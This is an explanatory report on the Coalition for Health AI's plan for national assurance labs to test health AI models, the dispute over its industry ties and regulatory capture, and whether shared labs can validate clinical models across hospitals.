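# The Coalition for Health AI's plan for assurance labs and the dispute over its industry ties

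## The coalition, its plan for testing labs and the case for them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software only when it counts as a medical device. Tools that handle billing or scheduling, and some that look for early signs of disease, can reach hospitals with no outside test. In December 2023 the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, proposed to close this gap with a national network of "assurance labs". The labs would test health AI models for developers or buyers against agreed standards and report the results. Biden administration officials endorsed the idea. Startups, investors, House Republicans and later the Trump administration's health officials called it regulatory capture, meaning the rules would serve the companies they ought to restrain. CHAI dropped the labs in 2025.

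### What the FDA does not review

Congress set the current boundary in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024). These include hospital administration software, electronic patient records and general wellness apps. The act also excluded some software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Developers may struggle to tell whether this last exclusion covers their product.

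The FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices by August 2024, most of them for radiology. AI tools that fall outside the definition of a device get much less scrutiny. In its strategic plan for AI, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, acknowledged that such tools "may not currently undergo regulatory review, validation, or testing" (HHS, 2025). Its examples included software that predicts which patients will miss appointments and algorithms that help insurers decide whether to approve care in advance.

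One federal rule, HTI-1, applies to some of these tools. Issued by the HHS office for health information technology (ONC), it required makers of certified electronic health records to start disclosing basic facts about the predictive tools in their products in January 2025, including each tool's intended use and known risks. But the rule creates no approval process, and the seller supplies the information.

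### How CHAI began

Healthcare Dive dates CHAI's founding to 2021, while the Congressional Research Service gives December 2022, as did CHAI's own leaders in their December 2023 proposal. In a June 2023 interview with Healthcare Innovation, *MITRE's Brian Anderson, M.D., Explains Coalition's AI Blueprint*, co-founder Anderson said that he, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic and Michael Pencina of Duke had got together "about a year and a half ago", which means late 2021. CHAI was then a handful of volunteers, with no incorporation date to settle the question. Most likely, the earlier date marks those first conversations and the later one marks when the founders considered the coalition established.

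Anderson had been a family doctor for low-income patients in Massachusetts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. He moved into health technology and became chief digital health physician at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. People kept asking him and his co-founders how to build and maintain medical AI properly, he told Healthcare Innovation. The founders counted more than 130 published standards and found no agreement among them.

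Their first substantial answer was CHAI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare*, published in April 2023. Google, Microsoft, Optum (a health insurer's subsidiary) and several leading academic hospitals took part in the discussions behind it, and staff from the FDA, ONC and four other federal bodies observed. The contributors' evidence included a review of 415 published models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from medical images, which found that none met its intended purpose.

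Most of the blueprint concerns principles such as safety and fairness, but its closing chapter outlines the labs. Health systems and vendors would submit tools for evaluation, and a public registry, modelled on the government's register of clinical trials, would hold the results. The contributors required the labs to be independent, so that they could set minimum standards without picking winners. They also wrote that validation "should be done locally", or at least under local conditions, which is in tension with a national network and later became a point of dispute.

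CHAI relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024, with financial help from MITRE. CHAI (2024) named Anderson its first chief executive and Halamka chair of the board. In the same announcement, it described three other directors as co-founders: Nigam Shah of Stanford, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It listed Pencina only as a board member, although Anderson says Pencina attended the first meeting. Nine days later CHAI (2024) listed 24 founding partners. Twenty were nonprofits, mainly hospital systems, and the other four were Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft.

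### The proposal of December 2023

The plan appeared in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, online in December 2023 and in print the next month. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) argued that the country had plenty of guidance on evaluating health AI but no public mechanism for applying it to actual models. They wanted a partnership of government and private organisations to build one.

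Two of the nine authors were serving federal officials. Troy Tazbaz directed the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, and Micky Tripathi headed ONC. Both took non-voting seats on CHAI's board in March 2024.

Suppose a company sells a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Under the proposal, the company or a hospital thinking of buying the model could take it to a lab, a shared resource for developing and validating models. The lab would measure the model's accuracy and look for bias, then do the same for separate groups of patients, since a good average can hide poor results for a minority.

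An accurate model might still not be worth using. *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2024), a summary for the Mayo Clinic's technology arm, therefore includes among the tests a simulation of what would happen if staff acted on the model's output, given the hospital's policies and capacity for extra work. A clinic with one person making calls gains little from a model that flags two hundred likely absentees a day. Prospective studies, which follow the model's use forward in time, would then show whether staff could work with it. The lab could continue to monitor the model's performance after a hospital began using it.

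The results would go into a national registry. The authors wanted the public as well as hospitals and developers to have access to it, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance Networks*. Anderson had earlier told Healthcare Innovation that a patient at Mass General Brigham in Boston, for example, could look up the models in use there and ask a doctor whether they suited a person like them. He conceded that the existing register of clinical trials was hard to navigate and that CHAI had not worked out how to do better.

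Besides testing models, the labs could help developers repair faulty ones, for instance by reducing their bias, and help put federal regulatory guidance into effect. Both services are useful, but they make the labs less clearly neutral. A lab that has helped to fix a model has some stake in the grade it then gives, and a lab that helps to apply federal guidance starts to look like part of the regulator.

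The authors considered other arrangements. Each health system could run its own lab, but Halamka and Cerrato objected that smaller systems lack the resources of big academic centres. They also thought it ethically unattractive for large AI developers to run commercial labs. The JAMA authors raised the possibilities of government-run national labs and of equipping developers to test their products at each site. Halamka and Cerrato also warned that if a national network ignored the needs and workflow of local providers, the algorithms it approved would probably fall short.

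With so much open, the JAMA authors advised a modest start: a small number of labs trying diverse approaches.

### Thirty labs

Anderson departed from that advice less than three months after the article appeared. On 8 March 2024, he told a National Institutes of Health seminar that CHAI expected about 30 labs to be set up that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He said the labs would publish report cards on every model they tested, and he compared these to the product ratings in *Consumer Reports*.

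Anderson argued for many labs because AI meant to serve the whole country needs data from the whole country, including inner-city Chicago, rural Kansas and the Navajo Nation. A few labs at famous hospitals would not supply that. But in the same talk he said that nobody had agreed on metrics for generative AI, which produces text or images, and that the field needed to experiment. It is hard to see how 30 labs could have applied a common test in 2024 when part of the test did not exist. By September he was speaking of 32 candidate sites, with the first two labs due by the end of the year, a deadline CHAI also missed.

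Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford as hosts for the assurance labs. Each was a founding partner of CHAI and had a senior figure on CHAI's board.

### Draft rules for the labs and the model card

CHAI responded to worries about independence by proposing to certify the labs. CHAI (2024) released a draft framework in October 2024, written with several would-be labs and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which accredits laboratories. The draft was based on ISO 17025, the main international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. ONC had used the same standard in its programme for certifying electronic health records. CHAI added requirements on the quality of test data, taken from draft FDA guidance, and said that labs must protect developers' data and intellectual property.

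CHAI's statements about conflicts of interest are not entirely consistent. In October, it announced that labs would have to disclose any conflict with a model's developer. Anderson described a stricter rule to Healthcare Dive, saying that CHAI would verify that labs had no financial connection with the developers whose models they tested. *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI's explanation of the scheme for a general audience, describes the standard as meant to help ensure that labs are free of commercial conflicts. A university hospital that tests a model from a company it has invested in could comply with a disclosure rule and still violate a rule against financial ties. CHAI would have had to choose between the two rules in the final version, due in April 2025.

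Anderson told Fierce Healthcare, in *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*, that he expected members to ask for tighter standardisation so that developers could not shop around for the lab most likely to give a good result. He also admitted that CHAI had not worked out how poorer health systems would keep checking their models after deployment, which he said "deeply concerns me". The certification programme was to begin with labs that tested models before hospitals bought them, so monitoring after deployment, the hardest part of the JAMA plan, would have come last.

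CHAI released a draft model card with the draft rules, a standard summary that it likened to a nutrition label. A developer would fill in the model's purpose, the patients it suits, its performance, the upkeep it needs, and its known risks and biases. CHAI designed the card to satisfy HTI-1, in which ONC had specified the required information but not the layout. Anderson said the card included more technical detail than the rule required, and any health AI developer could use it, including those whose products aren't used with a certified health record. The card also had a large practical advantage over the rest of the plan because developers could use it without labs.

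### The supporters' case

The most influential argument in Washington concerned the FDA's limited capacity. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said at CHAI's launch event in March 2024 that his agency lacked the resources to create a framework for overseeing AI. He called the issue "too large to be contained within the FDA", Fierce Healthcare reported.

Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's centre for medical devices, put the point more bluntly to a House subcommittee that May. The agency had authorised some 900 AI devices, mostly for what he called lower-level diagnostic functions. Fox reports in *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps* that Shuren expected the number of AI products to "skyrocket" and thought the FDA would never have the resources to review them all. He added that the existing framework was designed around hardware and did not fit generative AI,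 which needed closer monitoring after products went on sale. He proposed certification by third parties, which he told members "would require help from Congress".

Shuren's testimony strongly supports outside testing in general, but it is weaker support for CHAI's network in particular, because the FDA's limits depend on the type of tool. The agency has legal authority over an AI tool that reads X-rays but may lack the staff to review it. A lab's report could inform that review, but according to Shuren, Congress would have to pass a law before outside certification could relieve the agency of the work. The FDA has no authority over a billing tool, so hiring more reviewers would not help. Voluntary labs could do some good there without a new law, since a hospital can require a test report before it buys.

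The other main argument concerned fairness between hospitals and did not depend on the FDA. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) described health systems under growing pressure to adopt AI with no formal system for judging how well it works. A large academic centre can assemble a team to test it, but a rural clinic usually cannot, so if every hospital must do its own testing, the quality will depend on its budget. The JAMA authors warned that such differences in standards and resources would cause the technology to spread unequally, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint: Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*. A shared lab would give the clinic the same report as the academic centre. It would also spare developers from proving the same thing to each customer, which is why the authors expected the labs to speed up adoption.

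Pooling also has a statistical benefit. A hospital that sees a rare failure once will probably attribute it to chance, but the blueprint's contributors pointed out that combining reports from many sites can reveal a pattern that no single site would recognise. Pooling also helps with small groups of patients, since one hospital may have too few of them to measure anything. Shared criteria would make products comparable. The JAMA authors noted that each study of a model at the time used its own measures, so a buyer with two studies often could not tell which model was better.

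Anderson often added that other industries already worked this way. He told Healthcare Dive that independent bodies test cars and aircraft before anyone rides in them, and elsewhere he cited the safety mark on household electrical goods. The comparison supports the need for an outside tester. It is weaker support for relying on a central test, because a clinical model, unlike a household appliance, may work differently from one site to another. CHAI replied that the labs would complement local validation, and that hospitals without the expertise to validate models themselves would have at least some check on them.

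### How far the government committed itself

On 17 September 2024 Andrea Palm, the deputy secretary of HHS, told a health data conference in Washington that the department would work with industry on "delivering a national network of assurance labs". Her speech could have led listeners to believe that the labs were government policy. Fierce Healthcare called the announcement a mistake. Anderson, whose organisation was trying to build such a network, told the outlet that he did not know what the announcement meant.

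The department was much more cautious in writing than Palm had been four months earlier, when she spoke of delivering a network. HHS published its strategic plan in January 2025, days before Donald Trump took office, and cited the JAMA article in it. HHS anticipated "the need for a public/private approach to quality assurance" of health AI, because there will be so many applications to evaluate and because local conditions matter. It wrote that it "may consider whether there are areas where rulemaking may be appropriate", and gave the example of rules "motivating and supporting nationwide public-private approaches to validate AI". The plan also lists CHAI among industry efforts, next to a separate network of hospitals working on responsible AI.

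## The charge of regulatory capture and CHAI's answers

Opponents of the labs accused CHAI of a conflict of interest, because organisations with their own AI products would be testing other people's. They also accused it of regulatory capture, because the government seemed to be letting those organisations do its job. An evaluator who stands to gain from the result has a conflict of interest, even if the evaluator is honest. To show capture, critics would need evidence that influence over a regulator had affected what the regulator did. They rarely separated the two charges, but the evidence for a conflict of interest is much stronger.

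### Startups and investors object

About a week after CHAI launched as a nonprofit in March 2024, Reader (2024) reported in Politico that startups and their investors were turning against the labs. They had taken no part in the planning and feared that the labs would benefit whoever ran them. Halamka, CHAI's chair, had said that major universities would probably host them. Julie Yoo, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied that several of the proposed reviewers ran incubators for AI companies, and that the incubators' products "could be in direct competition with the ones they are tasked to review".

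Punit Soni, who founded Suki AI, a maker of tools that reduce doctors' paperwork, found it telling that CHAI's partners were all large universities and technology companies. He warned that working only with large organizations raised the risk of regulatory capture, and that a high barrier to entry would make it hard for small firms to compete. Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, wanted government-regulated clinical trials at several sites, a stricter requirement than lab testing. The early opponents agreed on little beyond their objections to CHAI, since trials would have cost a startup far more than a lab test.

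Anderson told Reader that startups wanting a say in the standards should join CHAI. About 1,800 organisations had already joined, including more than 600 health systems. He said CHAI would be "a failure" if only universities and big technology companies led it. Halamka promised dues on a sliding scale, and Anderson said small rural health systems could also become assurance labs.

Open membership is a fair answer to the complaint about exclusion. It does not address Yoo's objection, because a startup that joins CHAI may still have to show its model to a hospital with a competing one.

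Yoo had her own interest in the dispute. Her firm, Andreessen Horowitz, lists the health AI companies Ambience and Hippocratic AI among her investments, and an assurance lab might well have tested companies like these. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that the firm's founders endorsed Trump in 2024 and have since backed a $100 million effort to influence AI policy. These interests explain her readiness to object, but they don't affect whether hospital incubators compete with startups.

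### The hearing and the letter to the FDA

Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican congresswoman from Iowa, raised the charge at a House hearing on 22 May 2024. Fox reports that she asked Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, whether the agency would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that some of CHAI's leaders worked for the Mayo Clinic, which she said had more than 200 AI deployments. She said the arrangement "does not pass the smell test" and showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture".

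She had reason to ask, because Shuren called for outside certifiers at the same hearing and CHAI was the obvious candidate. He answered that his centre had a liaison with CHAI, as it did with other AI coalitions, but did not use the group to review applications. He said the FDA might consider CHAI's work if it proved useful, but "they don't work for us, and we don't work for them". He partly accepted the complaint about membership, saying he had told CHAI to bring in more people from the medical device industry.

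On 18 June Miller-Meeks and three other House Republicans, Jay Obernolte, Brett Guthrie and Dan Crenshaw, wrote to Shuren. According to *The government can't ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (2025), a profile of Anderson, they called themselves "ardent supporters" of third-party expertise in regulatory review. But they objected to who would do the testing. CHAI's technology companies and large health systems all had "AI incubator businesses", they wrote, and including them presented "a clear conflict of interest". According to Aguilar's summary of the letter in *Lawmakers blast FDA for relationship to AI advocacy group* (2024), the lawmakers thought the FDA's partnership with CHAI would build that conflict into the setting of standards.

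The four also cautioned the agency against "outsourcing FDA equities", meaning its responsibilities, to groups that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. They asked what role the FDA would have in the labs and how the labs' work would differ from the agency's own power to approve devices.

Pencina, the CHAI board member from Duke, told Fierce Healthcare that the statement about small businesses was false. He said large technology companies had only one of the seven votes on the board. He later described the membership as one-third academic, one-third commercial, and one-third nonprofit health systems and advocacy groups, with "hundreds of startup members". He also denied that CHAI had any interest in "pushing a certain regulation".

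### Two officials leave the board

Within about three weeks of the letter, Tripathi and Tazbaz gave up their non-voting seats. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that he had become chief AI officer for all of HHS, which put him "into situations that could present conflicts". He said his departure was no reflection on CHAI. The FDA, speaking for Tazbaz, said there was "no longer a need to engage at that level". Anderson thanked both men and said CHAI would keep working closely with its federal partners.

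Neither explanation mentions the lawmakers, though MedTech Dive pointed out how soon the resignations followed the letter. The FDA's account is hard to accept as the full story because two weeks earlier the agency had defended its role in CHAI as regular practice, one of many such collaborations. Tripathi's explanation is more persuasive, but it also partly supports the critics. He already ran the office that wrote HTI-1, the disclosure rule that CHAI had designed its model card to satisfy, so the potential for conflict existed before his promotion.

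Joe Grogan and Naomi Lopez, founders of the AI Healthcare Working Group, took the dispute to the Justice Department's antitrust division on 15 July. Grogan and Lopez (2024) complained of a "cozy relationship" between senior officials and CHAI. They welcomed the resignations but thought the officials should never have joined the board. They wrote that government should not "cede authority and control to would-be competitors", and asked the department to examine whether the labs' structure, governance and use could harm competition. Pencina said both officials had obtained the proper federal approvals before joining the board, which means that they followed the rules but not that the arrangement was wise.

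Grogan had directed domestic policy in Trump's first White House and earlier led the Washington office of the drug company Gilead. Lopez had worked at the Cato Institute and the Goldwater Institute, which favour limited government. Their comment also attacked Biden's executive order on AI for imposing costs that only the largest companies could afford, so their criticism of CHAI was part of a wider case against regulation.

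### The letter on fee-based labs

In November 2024, after Trump's election victory, the same four House members wrote to Tripathi. HHS had by then publicly endorsed a national network of labs, and the lawmakers' concern had moved from the FDA's links with CHAI to the labs themselves. They were "particularly troubled" by the prospect of "fee-based assurance labs which would be comprised of companies that compete", Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They argued that established technology companies could gain an unfair advantage. They also questioned whether Tripathi's office had legal authority to create labs to supplement the FDA's reviews, and warned that overlapping agencies would confuse regulated companies. They asked him eleven questions and requested answers by 20 December.

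Tripathi's office declined to comment to Fox, and CHAI did not respond to her. But Anderson met Obernolte and other Republicans that November, and he told Axios that labs should have no "commercial entanglements with the vendor" whose model they test. He went further in the profile, suggesting that the final rules might bar a lab from evaluating a model if the lab had a "commercial opportunity to benefit".

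### The Trump administration's version

In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, made the most sweeping accusation in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that Biden's HHS had given CHAI and its backers "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". They called this regulatory outsourcing and compared CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. They also said that Biden appointees had sat on CHAI's board while the department was planning outside audits of health AI developers, and that CHAI "was designated as a top candidate". They said HHS would no longer let any private group act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator" and would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs.

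O'Neill told Politico that he had heard from people in the industry that startups felt they had to join CHAI, and that it could become a "cartel". He said nobody should feel forced to let a rival, or anyone "entangled with their competitors", examine their product. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, then warned on X of "a regulatory cartel".

Anderson wrote to members that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. He told Gizmodo that the government decides on regulation and CHAI adapts to it. He said that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were startups, which had joined to understand the hospitals they hoped to sell to. He later told Fierce Healthcare that people mistook CHAI's interest in transparency for an ambition to be "a quasi-regulatory entity or a gatekeeper".

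### Whether CHAI held or sought public power

O'Neill and Makary cite no rule, contract or grant that gave CHAI power to regulate. O'Neill told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority and later said he wanted to correct the perception that it was a regulator. Developers did not have to join CHAI or use its labs. CHAI came closest to an official function with its model card, which one of Tripathi's deputies praised in November 2024 as a way to comply with HTI-1, but companies could disclose the same facts in their own format.

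The claim about audits has slightly more support. HHS said in September 2024 that it would help deliver a network of labs, and CHAI was the best-known group trying to build one. Tripathi backed the concept that month, but he did not endorse CHAI and said HHS was watching several initiatives. The two officials had left the board by then, after about four months. Their role in writing the original JAMA proposal supports O'Neill and Makary's case better than the board seats do, but the article does not mention it.

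CHAI did have unusual access to regulators. Federal regulators belonged to its working groups, and senior officials regularly spoke at its events. At the launch, FDA commissioner Califf said the agency would look to CHAI, a private group with Microsoft on its board, for an approach to regulating generative AI. The profile of Anderson reports that CHAI attracted members who valued its perceived influence with regulators.

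CHAI's leaders also wanted a larger public role than their denials suggest. Anderson said in the profile that CHAI did not lobby or set standards. Yet CHAI's *Our goal* states its objective as to "develop and promote responsible AI standards", partly by certifying labs and publishing report cards in a national registry. CHAI would then do much of a regulator's work, though without the power to compel anyone. Duke University described a system to certify and register models before their widespread adoption. Anderson sought federal research money to develop evaluation tools, and in 2025 CHAI hired a former aide to Senator Mike Crapo as a lobbyist.

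CHAI, a private group, sought a semi-official role, and the government liked the idea. This fell short of regulatory capture, because HHS never issued a rule that required CHAI's tests or favoured its members. O'Neill and Makary described capture as if it had already happened, when it was at most a risk.

O'Neill's "cartel" remark is harder to dismiss, because the labs could control entry to the market without government backing. If enough hospitals refused to buy a model without a lab report, developers could not afford to ignore the labs, even though the law left them free to do so. The plan needed hospitals to do roughly this, because a report that no buyer asks for is of little use to a developer. Anderson's own explanation of why startups join, that CHAI's members are their customers, shows where the pressure could come from, but O'Neill named no startup that had felt it. By contrast,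 Rad AI's chief growth officer said that CHAI's model cards help startups deal with hospitals that each evaluate products differently, according to *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts* (Moura, 2025), a summary of reporting by Modern Healthcare.

### Who controlled CHAI

Only one of CHAI's seven voting directors, Horvitz of Microsoft, came from a large technology company. Pencina cited this count, and it is a good answer to the claim that Microsoft and Google ran CHAI.

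But the House members had also complained about large health systems, and the same count of votes supports that complaint. The directors from Mayo, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Duke held four of the seven votes, and three of those four institutions were also the planned hosts of the first labs. The conflict of interest lay mostly with the hospitals, although the lawmakers emphasized Microsoft and Google.

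Broad membership did little to change this. Anderson told Gizmodo that each company had only one seat in a working group and that startups outnumbered big technology companies there, but researchers from large companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, led many of the groups. The founding partners, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors, while startups that joined had no comparable guarantee.

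The money came disproportionately from large organisations too. Annual dues ran from $5,000 for small companies to $250,000 for larger ones. Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement under which the founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. The wording does not make clear whether this was the total or the amount from each. If each pledged that sum, the founders promised at least $5 million, which would make CHAI heavily dependent on hospitals that develop AI. If it was the total, an even split would come to about $310,000 or less each, roughly what a large corporate member pays in annual dues.

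Some startups paid CHAI a share of their revenue instead of a membership fee, one of them told Fierce Healthcare. CHAI did not disclose the terms. The arrangement seems inconsistent with the charge that CHAI existed to crush startups, since CHAI would earn more when these companies sold more. But it created a different conflict of interest, because it gave CHAI a reason to speak well of their products while it was vetting companies and recommending them to hospitals.

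Anderson, who worked at MITRE until 2024, had hoped early on that it would run CHAI. MITRE declined, citing potential conflicts with its duty to represent the government's interests.

### Whether labs would have judged their rivals

Halamka said in March 2024 that Mayo already had an assurance lab, which tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own. Yet Halamka and Cerrato had objected on ethical grounds to labs run by large AI developers. That reasoning seems to apply to Mayo too, since it is a hospital system with a technology arm and its own algorithms.

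The list of prospective labs had changed by the end of 2024. According to the profile, CHAI was certifying seven: Mayo Clinic Platform, UMass Memorial Medical Center and five startups. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were not among them. The charge that technology giants would be evaluating their challengers was therefore wrong about the first group of labs, but Yoo's narrower point about medical centres with AI businesses still applied to Mayo.

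CHAI's safeguards did not fully address Yoo's concern either. A rule against financial ties between a lab and a developer stops the lab from favouring a company it has invested in. Yoo feared that a lab would judge a company too harshly because it sold a competing product, which could happen even if the lab had no financial stake in that company. Anderson's later idea of excluding any lab with a "commercial opportunity to benefit" would have covered both cases, but it might also have kept Mayo from testing many of the products it knew best. CHAI had not adopted the idea when he described it, and in October 2024 some 80 people from member organisations were still discussing how labs should disclose their conflicts of interest.

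Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank close to Trump, noted that many of the institutions qualified to evaluate medical AI also develop it, which makes the problem hard to avoid. Testing requires patient records, clinicians and data scientists, and an organisation that has all of them usually builds models too. Coleman concluded that the FDA should have the main role and the trained staff to perform it. Shawn Griffin, who runs the accreditation body URAC, also argued that hospitals and vendors with money in AI have a conflict of interest when they police themselves. Griffin had a competing product to sell, because URAC had launched its own AI accreditation programme a month before.

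### Whether small firms would have borne the cost

Nobody knows what a lab test would have cost, because CHAI's members never settled who would pay for one. At their October 2024 meeting, some members asked whether certification would raise the price of AI products and strain hospital budgets. Halamka's sliding scale applied to membership dues and did not guarantee affordable testing.

Anderson's main argument on cost was that labs would be cheaper than multi-site clinical trials because they would use retrospective data (the records of past patients). This is true, but most of the tools at issue did not have to go through such trials. For a company selling scheduling software, the alternative to a lab test was whatever testing, if any, each hospital asked for.

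A fixed fee is a greater burden for a small company. If a test cost $50,000, a startup with $1 million in sales would spend 5% of its revenue on it, while Microsoft would spend a negligible share. But a startup that has to satisfy ten hospitals with ten separate evaluations might prefer to pay once for a report that all of them accept. Whether the labs would have hurt or helped small firms therefore depends largely on whether hospitals would have accepted the report in place of their own tests. CHAI said that lab tests would complement local validation, which suggests that many startups would have paid for both.

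## Whether shared labs could judge clinical AI

Even a lab with no stake in the result could mislead a hospital, because it would test a model on different patients from those the hospital treats. One shared test can replace hundreds of local ones if models usually perform about the same on both groups. If performance differs widely, every hospital still has to run its own tests, and the labs would save much less work than their supporters expected.

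### Why a good result may not carry over

A hypothetical model for detecting a serious condition might have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it does not flag 90% of those who don't. If 10% of the patients in a lab's data have the condition, then out of 1,000 patients the model flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not, so about 47% of its alerts are right. At a hospital where only 2% of patients have the condition, it flags 16 of the 20 ill patients in every 1,000 and 98 of the other 980, so only about 14% of its alerts, or one in seven, are right.

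Gaps like this are realistic. Stummer, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned by design* that hospitals see patients whom other clinicians have already selected, so disease is more common among them than in primary care. A buyer that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can redo the arithmetic from the lab's report. But that works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in both groups, which they often don't.

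*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary: patients differ between places, methods of measurement differ between places, and both change over time. A model that does well in one external test may therefore do badly at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later.

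Medical records also complicate testing because they reflect what staff do as well as how ill the patient is. In a 2025 letter on federal AI policy, AI leaders at UC San Diego Health and UCSF Health described a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly at several health systems. The model treated a prescription for intravenous antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection. A lab that only counted correct predictions might have rated the model highly. A lab that also examined the model's inputs and the timing of its alerts could have found the flaw once for every buyer. The case supports careful central testing as much as local testing.

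### Past records, trials and repeated local tests

Anderson's cheaper alternative to trials was to run models on past patients' records. He told Reader that CHAI also planned toolkits to help members monitor models and tune them to their own patients. Tests on past records can expose low accuracy, or poor results for particular groups, before anyone uses the model in care. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends reporting each site's results separately, which makes such tests more informative. A model that scores 85% everywhere is a safer purchase than one that averages 85% but ranges from 70% to 95%. However, a hospital buying the second model still wouldn't know where in that range its own results would fall.

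Past records also cannot show whether a model helps patients. Nemati, the San Diego professor who preferred regulated trials at several sites, told Reader that the sites should include more than large academic centres. He also thought models needed fine-tuning at each hospital that used them. Reader connected his view to a call in JAMA for regulation to focus on patient outcomes. Nemati co-wrote a study of a sepsis model at UC San Diego Health. According to the 2025 letter, the model reduced sepsis deaths there by 17%, or about 50 a year. The letter, which Nemati and Anderson both signed, calls this a best-case scenario. The study is much better evidence of benefit than an accuracy score, though it comes from a single health system.

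Trials are slow and expensive. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, Angus, Khera and colleagues' October 2025 report of a JAMA Summit on AI, calls them impractical as the default because developers release tools so quickly and a single tool might need several trials to cover its uses. Researchers had to enrol more than 400,000 people to find out whether a smartwatch could identify one heart rhythm disorder. Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million in federal money over three years to evaluate AI agents in heart failure care. That project is unusually large, but most startups could not afford even a tenth of it. Trials can also leave out small hospitals, since researchers short of money may stick to convenient sites such as academic centres. Angus and colleagues suggest cheaper designs, including trials that run inside electronic health records.

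Two of CHAI's directors, Shah and Pencina, had called for local testing. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina, Shah and colleagues argued that a test on outside data cannot establish that a model is safe or useful. Patients, care and record-keeping differ between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they wrote, so if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in all three, one would have to ask how.

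Under their approach, a hospital first runs the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", in which staff do not see its predictions about current patients, and compares those predictions with what happened. The hospital uses these results to tune the model before staff start to rely on it. It repeats the tests for as long as the model stays in use to catch drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change. The hospital can learn how its own staff respond to the alerts only once they are using the model.

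The article appeared two months before Shah and his co-authors proposed the labs in JAMA. The two proposals are compatible if a lab only rejects bad models and leaves the final decision to each hospital. But hospitals would then still have to do the most demanding part of the work.

Local tests have their own weakness, small sample sizes. Suppose the hospital in the example has records of only 20 patients with the condition, and the model catches 16 of them. The measured sensitivity is again 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the hospital cannot tell a good model from a mediocre one. A lab with thousands of cases could narrow that interval enough to tell them apart.

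Routine monitoring also does not establish that patients benefit. Angus and colleagues found that the standards proposed so far cover safety and compliance with procedures, but none addresses whether outcomes improve. Three of CHAI's leaders, Anderson, Shah and Saria, co-wrote the report and so endorsed its view that accuracy on past data does not necessarily indicate how a tool will affect care. The report proposes a national data network that would let researchers compare outcomes across many health systems while each system keeps its own records. This would be far more ambitious than the labs and would need federal support. The report cites as a possible model the $35 billion that the federal government spent to get hospitals to adopt electronic records.

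### Hospitals that cannot test for themselves

People at major hospital systems have told Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, that vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many could not pay that. At $300,000 each, 100 hospitals vetting the same algorithm would spend $30 million, much of it repeating one another's work. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, argue that a rational system would do much of this work once. Hospitals already rely on state licensing agencies instead of each assessing every doctor's competence from scratch.

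Cohen, however, does not think a central test would be enough. He told the Gazette that results can differ greatly between hospitals because of their staffing, training and resources. Hospitals would therefore still have to pay for some testing themselves. The savings from shared labs depend on how much that local testing would cost, and neither CHAI nor its critics offered an estimate.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses federal survey data to show that independent hospitals are less likely to test their predictive models than hospitals in multi-hospital systems. Among hospitals using such models in 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had checked accuracy on their own data, against 76% of those in systems. For monitoring after deployment, the figures were 38% and 62%. These percentages appear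 to count only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models.

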